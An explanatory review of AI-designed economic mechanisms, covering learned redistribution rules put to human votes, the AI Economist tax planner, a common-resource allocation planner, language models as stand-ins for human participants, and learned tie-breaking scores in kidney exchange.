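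In the simulated elections, two identical copies can each expect half of the votes. The program has to change one copy while keeping the other fixed, because copies that changed together would always tie and it would learn nothing. A small improvement wins the most votes when the contest is close. If *p* is the chance of winning a vote, the slope of the voting formula is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at an even split. Against a weak opponent, where the rule already wins 98% of the votes, the slope is about 0.02, so the same small improvement in the score wins about one thirteenth as many extra votes. Training against a copy keeps the contest close as the rule improves.

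### Behaviour shifted with the rule

Distribution shift is a change in people or behaviour that makes the training data a poor guide to what happens next. Here the new rule itself causes the change. To look for this shift, Balaguer and colleagues tested each round's participant models on the data from every other round. The further ahead a model had to predict, the worse it did relative to the model fitted in the round being predicted. For example, the relative error in predicting the fourth round's contributions was 23.3% for the second model and 13.8% for the third.

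The researchers conclude that people's contributions and votes changed with the rule. However, the third model was trained on 169 groups and the second on 118, and the fourth model's training data included the fourth round's games. Some of the gap would probably have appeared even if behaviour had stayed the same. A better-controlled test would train all the models on equal amounts of data and evaluate them on games that were in none of their training sets. The earlier study is more direct evidence that behaviour depends on the rule, since contributions fell under an equal split and rose under the libertarian rule.

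The learned rule also became stricter. Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and contributes none, while the others have 8 coins and contribute 2 each. The rule gave the richer player about 17% of the fund after four rounds of training and 6.1% after seven. An equal split would give that player 25%, and the liberal egalitarian rule nothing.

The final rule resembled the one from the earlier study, and under both, contributions below a threshold earned almost nothing. The earlier network had trained against the liberal egalitarian rule, so its threshold might have been useful only for beating that rule. The new result makes this less likely, although the two studies used the same game and a similar network design.

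### What the final vote showed

In the final test, new players tried the learned rule and the liberal egalitarian rule, in either order, then voted between them. The learned rule won 54.3% of the votes overall and at least half at every level of inequality. Contributions were similar under the two rules, and so was the balance between total earnings and equality.

A test that allowed for similar votes within a group gave a p-value below 0.06. If players had no real preference between the rules, a result at least this far from an even split would occur in up to 6% of such trials. This does not mean that the learned rule has a 94% chance of being more popular, because that chance also depends on how likely this was before the trial. The result narrowly misses the customary 5% threshold, but that does not show that the rules are equally popular. If the test was two-sided, the figures are compatible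 with a true vote share between about 50% and 59%. Balaguer and colleagues do not say how many people voted in the trial.

Some summaries overstate this result. In a workshop abstract, Balaguer and colleagues wrote that people "consistently preferred" the learned mechanisms to baselines, and the 2025 review by Tacchetti and colleagues also refers to baselines in the plural. The full paper reports one narrow win over one baseline. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that the method found a rule about as popular as a strong philosophical baseline that was not used in training.

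The method also requires people to live under unfinished rules. The first 73 groups played under a random rule, which is acceptable in a short paid game but not in a tax system. The researchers suggest ruling out harmful policies in advance or starting from a rule trained in simulation. They also warn that people may vote strategically, for instance to steer the next version of the rule.

### Copying people or inferring what they want

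HCMD-zero copies people's choices without assuming anything about their goals. The alternative is to infer each person's utility function, a formula for how much they value each outcome, and then work out what they would do under a new rule. This approach can predict choices nobody has yet made, as long as the function is right and people act on it.

The same behaviour often fits several utility functions. Suppose two players give nothing in the last round under an equal split. One cares only about money, while the other is happy to give when others do but stopped after they held back. Switching to the libertarian rule would not tell them apart, because both might then give everything. But if most of the group began to contribute under an equal split, the second player would join in and the first would not. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that once a group has settled into stable behaviour,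 people rarely make the choices that would reveal what they want.

Imitation breaks down when people respond to something that never happened in the data. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) analyses a mediator that learns from an expert how to coordinate people by recommending actions. Suppose a navigation service copies an expert dispatcher and sends drivers along the same routes. As long as everyone follows the advice, traffic flows as it did before. But one driver may find a shortcut, and the service has no record of how the dispatcher would have redirected the others in response. The service can therefore match the expert's results but have higher regret, meaning that drivers have more to gain from ignoring its advice.

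Experiments on risky choices suggest that theory helps most in new situations. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) found that economic models of people's choices between lotteries transferred more reliably to new domains than two popular machine-learning algorithms did. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) adds that the algorithms did better within a domain, while the economic models did better when the training and test data involved different lotteries. Training a mechanism deliberately creates that kind of difference between training and test data. But people choose lotteries alone, so the result may not carry over to games in which they respond to each other.

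The more recent *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its planner infers hidden traits, such as skills or preferences, from participants' behavior and uses them to predict how participants will respond to its policy. The method assumes that each participant's traits stay fixed, which would be a problem if living under a rule changes what people want.

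### A planner for people who are still learning

In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer and colleagues needed no human records for training because they used simulated players that adjusted their contributions to earn more. The program updated the rule only after the players had adapted to it. If the rule and the players had adapted at the same speed, the rule would always have suited behaviour the players had just abandoned.

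The investment game shows why the speed of learning matters. Under the libertarian rule, every coin contributed earns a profit of 0.6. A simulated player with endowment *e* who gives a fraction ρ then adjusts that fraction as follows:

$$\rho_{\text{new}}=\rho+0.1\times 0.6\,e$$

The factor 0.1 is the learning rate in the study. If simulated players with endowments of 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 all start by giving half, the richest gives its whole endowment after nine steps, but the poorest gives only 68% of its endowment after ten. A rule that rewards extra contributions more steeply could speed up learning. But the poorest player learns slowly because of the learning formula, and real people may not learn more slowly just because they have less at stake.

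The researchers also tested the method on 12 two-player games in which the trained program was itself one of the players. It matched the best standard strategy in 11 of them and beat every alternative in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. One version of the method did not need to know how the other player learned. At each update, it tried 256 slightly different copies of the program and moved towards those that earned the most. In principle, this would work with real people too, but 10,000 updates would require more than 2.5 million separate learning runs.

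### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Researchers can describe a new rule to a language model and see how the model plays under it before any person has. Some already train policies this way. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a planner adjusts tax rates in response to simulated workers, each with an invented biography. This is useful only if the models' behaviour changes with the rules as people's does.

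The most encouraging results concern people's first response to an unfamiliar game. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, started from a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. The researchers instructed language models to reason to different depths and fitted the mixture of depths to fewer than 200 human responses. They then defined 883,320 new games and had 4,500 people play a random 1,500 of them. On average, the instructed models assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as models without instructions did, and 1.38 times as much as equilibrium theory did. These were single decisions, but a mechanism for repeated use also depends on how people behave in later rounds.

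*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* found that eight of eleven models matched people's average contribution in the first round of a public goods game, but none did in the last. It also changed the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal normally leaves both with nothing, but in this version it gave the responder 40 points. Only one of twelve models refused offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Another accepted every offer, even those of 10. In a different game, listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. These were fairly small models that could run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

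Information about real people's past behaviour can help language models simulate people. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave language models profiles drawn from earlier experiments and asked them to simulate new people under new rules. A simulation scores 0 if it is no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 if it is as close to the human results as another human sample would be.

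| Type of game | No profile | Best single feature | All available features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Money requests | 12.2 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

The most useful feature in public goods games was how sharply a person cut their contributions after others behaved badly. A redistribution mechanism also has to anticipate this response. But a profile that helps in one kind of game can do harm in another. For example, profiles from the money-request games lowered the public goods score to −68.

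The money-request scores compare the overall mix of choices across many payoff rules. When Na and colleagues checked predictions for each payoff rule separately, the models did better without profiles. So a simulation can match how often people make each choice overall but still mispredict what they choose under a particular rule. A designer choosing between rules needs accurate predictions for each one.

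Models also vary too little in their choices. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tested eight models on a game in which two players take turns either to claim most of a growing pot or to pass. Without extra instructions, most models played far more predictably than people. Telling them how much real participants had valued other people's earnings reduced the average error by 25% in one version of the game and 36% in the other. Even so, in the first version, flipping a coin at every turn came closer to human behaviour than six of the eight models. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, identify a possible cause in the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant.

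A designer may only need to know which of two mechanisms people will handle better. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, found that three large language models, like people, strayed further from the theoretically best bids in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. However, their errors differed from people's in size and often in direction. People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, while most of the models that erred bid too little. A fourth model, trained to reason at length, bid almost perfectly, so its errors were too small to show which auctions people find difficult.

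*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compares two ways of assigning applicants to places. Under deferred acceptance, applicants propose to their favourite options first, and each option provisionally keeps the best applicant so far. Reporting preferences truthfully is always an applicant's best strategy. A modified version can give applicants better places but sometimes rewards misreporting. In an earlier experiment, about 55% of people reported truthfully under the original mechanism and 70% under the modified one. For the language models, even the order was reversed, with 95% reporting truthfully under the original and 87% under the modified version. A designer who used the models to predict which mechanism gets more truthful reports from people would have chosen the wrong one.

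## Rules trained to maximise welfare: taxes and a common resource

The redistribution rules were judged by votes. Researchers have also written formulas for the welfare of the group and trained rules to maximise them. But in a study of a shared resource, players rated a simple rule more highly than the trained one, which earned them slightly more.

### A planner that sets tax brackets

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to set income taxes in a simulated economy with four or ten workers. The workers move around a grid collecting wood and stone. They can sell these to each other, or use one unit of each to build a house, which earns between 10 and 30 coins depending on the worker's skill. Every action takes effort. The workers are reinforcement-learning programs rewarded for coins minus effort, with each extra coin worth a little less than the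 last. The less skilled builders learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learned to buy them and build, although nobody programmed this division of labour.

Each simulation lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a second program, the planner, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. Its inputs include what the workers own and earn but not how skilled they are. All the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

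Because the workers and the planner learn at the same time, a worker may face high taxes before learning to earn anything, and stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the penalty for effort first and taxes second, and exposed the workers to random tax schedules before the planner began to optimise. When the planner started optimising too early, it failed to improve.

The main objective multiplied equality by productivity:

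$$\text{score}=\Big(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}\Big)\times\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i$$

*N* is the number of workers and *C* is how many coins each has after taxes. Suppose four workers have 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins after taxes. The total is 100, the Gini coefficient is 0.45, and the score is 0.4 × 100, or 40. A tax that left them with 15, 15, 15 and 45 coins would reduce the total to 90 but raise the score to 60.

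The formula looks like an even compromise, but multiplying it out reveals more definite values. If *k* is a worker's place in line from poorest to richest, the score equals

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{2(N-k)}{N-1}\,C_{(k)}$$

With four workers, a coin has a weight of 2 if it belongs to the poorest, 1.33 if it belongs to the second poorest, 0.67 if it belongs to the second richest, and 0 if it belongs to the richest. The planner has reason to let the richest worker prosper only because it can tax that worker's income and because the others earn money by selling to that worker. Multiplying two attractive quantities can therefore give someone a weight of zero, even if the designer would hesitate to choose that weight directly.

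### The result against standard taxes

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with no taxes, with a version of the 2018 US federal schedule, and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Saez's formula gives the best marginal tax rate τ at each income *z*:

$$\tau(z)=\frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+\alpha(z)\,e(z)}$$

*G* is the average weight the designer places on people who earn more than *z*. The term α compares the income earned right around *z* with the number of people earning more than *z*. The elasticity *e* measures how strongly people's earnings respond to the share they keep. With made-up values of 0.4 for *G* and 2 for α, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 26%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 9%.

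Those two elasticities come from the simulation. A standard statistical estimate from the workers' incomes and taxes was about 0.87, but Saez's formula produced the most welfare when the researchers set the elasticity to about 3. The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins led the best builder to buy fewer materials. Prices fell, and the two poorest workers lost income even though they never earned enough to pay that rate.

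The researchers gave Saez's formula its best-performing elasticity, which made it a strong baseline. In an economy where 100 workers each made a single decision about how much to work, the planner set nearly the same taxes as the formula, as expected, because the formula is optimal there. In the trading economy, the planner beat the formula on equality times productivity by more than 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. When the objective was a sum of the workers' utilities weighted towards those with low incomes, the gains were 8% and 2%. The planner had the highest average score on both objectives in all six versions of the economy, although in one version its lead over the US schedule on equality times productivity was small enough to be due to chance.

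High-earning workers in the simulation also learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between years of low and high income. Suppose a schedule takes 40% of income between 40 and 160 coins, 10% of anything above that and nothing below. A worker who earns 150 coins every year pays 88 over two years, but one who earns 40 in the first year and 260 in the second pays only 58. The planner lost more revenue when workers alternated their income, but still collected more than the other tax systems.

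### High rates on low incomes, and no human data

On average, the planner set its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest on income from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. During training it also raised the rate on the first 9 coins. This schedule looks unfair because the poorest workers pay a high rate on their income while high earners pay a low rate on part of theirs.

The equal rebate can leave the poorest worker better off even when low incomes are taxed heavily. Suppose four workers earn 5, 20, 40 and 100 coins, and the only tax is 50% on the first 10. The poorest pays 2.5 coins and the others pay 5 each. Everyone then gets back 4.4, so the poorest worker gains 1.9 coins and each of the others loses 0.6. In the four-worker simulation, the most skilled builder transferred 46% more to the others than under the baselines. The objection still has some force, because even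 with the rebate, the poorest worker in the example keeps only 0.63 of each additional coin, which is a weak incentive to work more. A government that copied the tax rates without the rebate would take a large share of small incomes and leave the poorest worse off.

The rates would also be hard to justify to taxpayers. Zheng and colleagues concede that they cannot explain the schedules intuitively, and the schedules varied with details such as which workers started near the wood.

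Zheng and colleagues defend training without human data by arguing that people have good reason to respond rationally to taxes, because the stakes are high and taxes recur every year. They also say that the results are not ready for use in real policy.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) tested one of the learned schedules with people in *The AI Economist*, an earlier version of the work. After finding a 16% gain over Saez's formula in simulation, they paid online workers in the US to play a simplified game. They removed trading because none of their interfaces for it was usable, and divided the bracket limits by three because people produced less than the programs. In the first batch, 58 people played under four tax systems. On equality times productivity, the learned schedule did about as well as Saez's and was significantly better only than having no taxes. In a second batch, it beat all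 three baselines on a measure that gave more weight to poorer players.

The experiment with people did not test the 16% gain, because the planner in the simulations could change its rates every year, while people faced a fixed schedule that had only been competitive with Saez's in simulation. People also blocked each other's way to resources and trapped each other in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

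In *LLM Economist*, where language models simulate both the workers and the planner, the planner's taxes produced about the same welfare as a tax based on Saez's formula. Having the simulated workers vote periodically on which planner to keep made the long-run results more stable, but these votes are not evidence that real taxpayers would approve.

### A pool that players have to refill

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, by a team that included several of the redistribution researchers, studied a common resource with human participants from the start. The game is built around a pool of 200 units. In each round, a mechanism divides the pool among four players. Each player decides how much to return and keeps the rest as earnings. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can never hold more than 200 units, and once empty it stays empty.

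To keep the pool steady, the players have to return 1/1.4, or 71%, of what they receive. If the pool starts full, each player can then keep about 14 units a round indefinitely. If they all keep half instead, the pool shrinks by 30% a round, and fewer than 6 units remain after ten rounds. Each player is tempted to keep more than the sustainable share and let the others refill the pool.

The researchers' baselines mix two ways of dividing a pool of size *R*:

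$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4}+(1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Here *e* is what player *i* receives, and *c* is what each player returned in the previous round. The equal rule has *w* = 1, the proportional rule has *w* = 0 and the mixed rule has *w* = 0.5.

Under the equal rule, a player who returns one unit adds 1.4 to the pool but gets back only 0.35 in the next round. The proportional rule removes this problem but creates what the researchers call a poverty trap. As long as the pool is below its maximum, each player receives exactly 1.4 times what they returned, so a player who returns nothing receives nothing in any later round. Even a player who has fallen to 14 units must return everything, and so earn nothing, for three rounds to get back to 38. Players also have to return whole units, so anyone offered less than one unit must keep it and is then out of the game.

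### The first experiment

The researchers used imitation learning on 537 games played by people to build models of the participants. They then trained a planner to maximise the total that the simulated players kept over 40 rounds. This objective did not include a reward for equality. The planner was a neural network with a memory of earlier rounds, and it could leave part of the pool undistributed. A version without memory did slightly worse.

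In the first experiment, 160 new groups of four people played, 40 under each rule. They did not know how many rounds there would be, and nobody explained the rules to them.

| Rule | Total earnings | Gini coefficient of earnings | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Lowest | About 0.1 | 5%, all with four active players |
| Mixed | Higher than equal | About 0.1 | 30%, all with four active players |
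| Proportional | Highest of the three baselines | Just under 0.4 | 60%, none with four active players |
| Learned planner | About 150% above proportional | Just over 0.2 | 65%, including 55% with four active players |

The researchers write that four players remained in 55% "of these" surviving games. But 55% of 26 is 14.3, which isn't a whole number of games, so they probably mean 22 of all 40 games.

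Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules, but most of those groups ran out of resources and everyone earned little, so the low inequality is not a sign of success. Under the proportional rule, the pool often survived because most of the players had dropped out, leaving one person to look after it. The planner did not keep the pool going significantly longer than the proportional rule, but it kept more people in the game.

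The planner's advantage also grew with equality. Among games that lasted to the end, those with higher total earnings tended to be more equal under the planner and less equal under the proportional rule. The pattern under the planner makes sense if the most productive games are those in which all four players keep returning enough to the common resource.

Players in the game could not talk, vote or punish each other. Since the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, research on common resources has concentrated on how users govern themselves by such means. The experiment shows that a planner can do better than other rules imposed from above, but it did not compare any of them with self-government.

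### What the planner learned

When a player returned too little, the planner typically withheld resources for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer to bring the player back. The proportional rule excludes such a player permanently, and the equal rule doesn't react. The planner was also stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when it was full.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving the planner false readings of the pool in simulated games (*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, the preprint of the same study). When the reading was 90% too low, the planner divided resources about as unequally as the proportional rule. When it was too high, the planner shared more equally. Only the reading had changed, so the pool size reported to the planner must have caused the difference.

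The researchers also found that the planner's offers were more closely related to what players returned in the same round than to what they had returned in earlier rounds. They inferred that the planner used generous offers to encourage players to cooperate. But a player who receives more also has more to return, which would produce some of this pattern even if generous offers didn't make players more cooperative.

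### The planner reduced to one formula

The network itself was too complicated to explain to players, so the researchers looked for a simple rule that behaved like it. They kept the formula for the baselines but let the weight on equal sharing depend on how full the pool was:

$$w=\left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{k}$$

The researchers tried many values of *k* on the simulated players and chose 22, which gave the highest earnings. Raising a fraction to the 22nd power makes it tiny unless it starts out close to 1.

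| Units in the pool | How full | Weight on equal sharing | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0.00002% | Almost 0 |
| 180 | 90% | 9.8% | 4.4 |
| 194 | 97% | 51% | 24.8 |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 50 |

The rule is therefore almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing is offered less than one unit, and so can't return anything, until the pool reaches about 84% of its maximum. In simulation, rules that let players back in earlier did worse, because the returning players received too little to contribute usefully.

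Suppose the pool is full and everyone receives 50 units. Dana keeps all of hers, while the other three return 40 each. The pool falls to 168 units, and Dana's next offer is only 0.9. The others now receive about 56 each. If they return 45 each, the pool recovers to 189 units and Dana's next offer is 13.6. She is back after missing one round because the others returned more than was needed to keep the pool steady. If they had returned only 36 each both times, the pool would have stayed at 151 units and Dana would have remained shut out.

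In the second experiment, 40 groups played under each of three rules: proportional, simple and planner. The planner and the simple rule both produced higher earnings than the proportional rule and kept more people in the game, with no detectable difference between the two. The simple rule also led to the most equal outcomes. Its earnings were similar to the planner's even though the simulated players that helped to select it were trained without data from people playing under such a rule.

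The simple rule did not match the planner exactly. According to the preprint, the planner sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount, and the simple rule did so much less often.

### Higher earnings and lower ratings

The researchers then trained new participant models on 990 games, including games under the first planner and the simple rule, and used these models to train a second planner. In the third experiment, 80 groups played under this planner and 80 under the simple rule. The planner's groups earned slightly more (p < 0.05), but earnings were clearly more equal under the simple rule.

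After the game, players rated their mechanism, which the instructions called a manager. Those who had played under the simple rule gave it higher ratings for fairness, for being easy to understand and for encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. Koster and colleagues had optimised their redistribution rule for popularity. The objective here counted only units kept, and the rule that did best on it was less popular than the simple rule.

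No player chose to give up money for fairness, because each group had only one manager and its members could not know what they would have earned under the other.

The players had also received different kinds of explanation. Those under the simple rule learned that the manager tends to give to everyone when there is plenty in the pool, and to favour those who returned the most when there is little. Those under the planner learned only that it aimed to help all players make as much money as possible, a message the researchers deliberately made less informative. Because of this difference, the experiment can't show whether players preferred the simple rule itself or preferred having a rule explained to them.

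Both are plausible. The simple rule was more equal, and most people would be annoyed at being cut off after returning a good share. But someone who is cut off without knowing why has an extra reason to call the manager unfair, and it is not surprising that people found an explained rule easier to understand.

A better design would use four sets of groups, two under each rule. In each pair, one set would get the full explanation and the other only the aim. This would have been possible because the description of the simple rule was also broadly true of the planner it came from. A government choosing between a formula and a neural network might still find the original comparison useful, since a formula is easier to explain in practice, but it should not expect the formula to be as popular without the explanation.

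Explaining the proportional rule to players did not make it work as well as the second planner. In the fourth experiment, 40 groups played three games in a row under the planner and 40 did so under the proportional rule. The instructions for the proportional rule said that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer. The planner's groups, who again knew only its aim, earned more in all three games. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third, while earnings under the proportional rule fell.

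All the players came from the UK and the US, and the researchers collected no information on age, gender or income, so they cannot tell whether some kinds of people fared worse than others under the planner. In simulations for the preprint, the researchers penalised the second planner for inequality. As they increased the penalty, earnings became steadily more equal but lower.

### Networks of players

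In practice, the users of a resource rarely all share one pool. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, placed 50 simulated players in a network. Each player shares a pool with their neighbours and also belongs to each neighbour's pool. Players contribute either to all their pools or to none, and they tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. Players with many connections need more resources before they can contribute.

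The two basic rules failed much as they had with people. Equal sharing reduced both cooperation and resources to almost nothing. Proportional sharing kept about half of the players cooperating, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.65. In networks with a few highly connected players, a trained planner raised cooperation to nearly 100%, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3.

All eight attempts to train the program without guidance failed, as did all eight in which it first imitated the equal and proportional rules. When the researchers added a rule from the common-resource study that shifts between the two as the pool fills, seven of eight attempts succeeded.

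Oin and colleagues then approximated the planner with a mixture of simpler rules that depends on how well connected the player at the centre of a pool is. Poorly connected players sometimes keep more of their own pool, which protects them from running out. The mixture mostly divides pools around players with a middling number of connections in proportion to contributions, and it divides pools around the best-connected players more equally when resources are plentiful.

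The planner's results deteriorated in two of the four types of network when it was tested on new networks and over 20,000 steps instead of the 200 used in training. The simplified version's results held up in all four. This supports simplification more strongly than the experiment with people did, because the simpler rule was also more robust to distribution shift. However, the players followed a fixed formula for copying their neighbours, and no human has yet played under either rule.

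### Language models as allocators

A language model can also allocate resources directly, without being trained to do so. Its allocations then reflect whatever values its general training produced. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, asked 20 language models to hand out tasks, one at a time, to a group of 12 recipients of unequal ability. Tasks stood for job opportunities, so a recipient who got more was better off. The score was one minus the Gini coefficient of tasks received, multiplied by the return on the cost of the work. This formula is nearly the same as the AI Economist's, but it measures equality of opportunities instead of income.

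| Allocator | Score |
|---|---|
| Give each task to whoever has had the fewest | 36.5 |
| Give each task to one of the most productive recipients | 31.2 |
| Best language model (DeepSeek-V3-0324) | 30.1 |
| Choose at random | 27.6 |
| Lowest-scoring language model (GPT-5-High) | 18.0 |

Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models. Most of them favoured the recipients they judged most capable, and several that ranked near the top for general conversation relied too heavily on the ability ratings they received at the start, even when results contradicted those ratings. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models, which were given only the last three turns of the record, while the simple rules used running totals. Newer models have since replaced all 20. The recipients were small language models, and no welfare was at stake.

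The models' priorities also changed with the wording of their instructions. Limiting the best model to a one-sentence answer lowered its equality score from 0.59 to 0.45. Across the ten models that Shi and colleagues tested with other prompts, threatening a penalty for inequality raised the equality score by 0.08 on average and reduced efficiency. A change to the prompt that has nothing to do with the recipients can thus alter how much weight a language model gives to equality, whereas a trained planner or a fixed formula has an objective that someone can write down and dispute.

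## Kidney exchange priorities learned from public judgements

The common-resource planner could cut a player off whenever that raised total earnings. In kidney exchange, researchers have given learned values a much smaller role, using them only to choose between options that save the same number of people.

Many people who need a kidney know someone who is willing to donate one but is medically incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other's patient. Longer cycles work the same way, with each donor giving to the next pair's patient and the last donor giving to the first. Surgeons carry out all the operations in a cycle at the same time, because a donor whose own patient already has a kidney might back out. Most exchanges therefore limit cycles to two, three or four pairs. A computer program searches for the feasible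 set of swaps with the most transplants.

Several sets of swaps are often equally large. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both, so two patients get a kidney and the third does not. If nobody tells the program how to choose, the result depends on details of its code. Most exchanges use weights to do this. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) described these weights as often opaque and set ad hoc by a committee, and tried learning them from members of the public instead.

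### From survey answers to scores

The researchers ran their surveys in 2016 and 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked 100 people to name four patient traits that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not. Among the traits that ought to count, respondents named age 80 times, health-related behaviour such as diet or drug use 53 times, and general health 44 times. The researchers kept only these three, since the next trait, having dependents, had just 18 mentions. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its total. Respondents might also have accepted other traits, such as a criminal record, if asked about them directly.

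Each trait then got two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. For every pair, each of 289 new participants had to choose which patient should receive the only available kidney.

Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the 8,092 choices into patient scores. In their version, all scores are positive, and a patient's chance of being preferred over another is that patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. They set the highest score to 1.

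| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
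| 70 | Frequent | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The researchers also fitted a simpler model, in which each unfavourable trait multiplies the score by a fixed factor. The published scores for this model seem to be attached to the wrong patients. For example, the two young patients with one unfavourable trait each have printed scores of 0.291 and 0.132, so a young patient with both traits should score 0.291 × 0.132, or 0.038. The article lists 0.089 for that patient and 0.038 for another. Reassigning the scores to fit the model and the survey answers gives factors of 0.29 for skin cancer, 0.13 for frequent drinking and 0.09 for being 70, and the same ranking as in the table above. The simulations did not use these scores, so the slip doesn't affect them.

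### Breaking ties and nothing more

The adapted program solves the matching problem twice. It first counts every patient equally and finds the largest possible number of transplants, *Q*. It then searches again among the sets of swaps *M* that reach this number, and picks the one whose recipients have the highest total score:

$$\max_{M}\ \sum_{v\in M}p_v\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |M|\ge Q$$

Suppose Farah has a score of 4 and George has a score of 1. The model predicts that a respondent would prefer Farah 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the time. Two sets of swaps each provide ten transplants and differ only in that one includes Farah and the other includes George. The nine patients they share add the same amount to both totals, so Farah's set is ahead by 3 points and she gets the kidney. She would get it every time this tie came up, even if only 51% of people preferred her.

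Suppose there is also a set that leaves Farah out but includes George and two more patients with scores of 1. It provides twelve transplants, so the adapted program must choose it. A program that maximised the total score would instead choose Farah's set, because her 4 points outweigh the other three patients' combined 3, and two fewer people would get a kidney. With the fitted scores, such a program could give up many more transplants, because one healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank would outweigh fourteen 70-year-olds with the same habits and health.

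Survey respondents only chose between one patient and another, so none of them had endorsed such a trade. The scores measure how often respondents preferred a patient, not how much more important they thought it was to save that patient. If everyone thought one patient had a slightly stronger claim, the model would give that patient a far higher score. Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties because they had no data on choices between different numbers of patients.

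They tested the program in 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. It matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. Without the scores, all eight kinds of patient had about the same chance of a match, but with them, the program matched patients of the top-ranked kind nearly twice as often as those of the bottom-ranked kind. Almost all of this difference came from pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. Although the scores only break ties, they can make a large difference to a type O patient's chance of a transplant.

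The order of the scores mattered far more than their size. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the program matched each kind of patient about as often as before. In principle, the two versions can disagree. Suppose one set of matches adds a patient of the top kind and one of the bottom kind, while another adds two of the second-highest kind. With the fitted scores, the first set totals 1.003 and the second 0.472, but with the evenly spaced scores, the first totals 1.993 and the second 1.998. Such cases evidently had little effect on how often each kind was matched. This is reassuring because the size of the scores is hard to justify, but it also means that a lot depends on getting the order right. The 30-year-old frequent drinker ranks just above the 70-year-old who rarely drank, and the model predicts that only 60%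 of people would agree.

### What one set of scores hides

Farah's 80% could mean that four fifths of the public would always choose her and one fifth would always choose George, or that everyone would choose her four times out of five. People have conflicting values in the first case and are unsure in the second, but pooling their answers produces the same scores.

*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), a follow-up using the same survey answers, tries to preserve the disagreement. It replaces the single set of scores with a probability distribution over the weights people might put on age, drinking and cancer. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the program draws a set of weights at random and uses it to rank the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. These weights represent the views of a random member of the public, not the donor's.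 The program still has to provide as many transplants as possible, but George would now win some of his ties with Farah.

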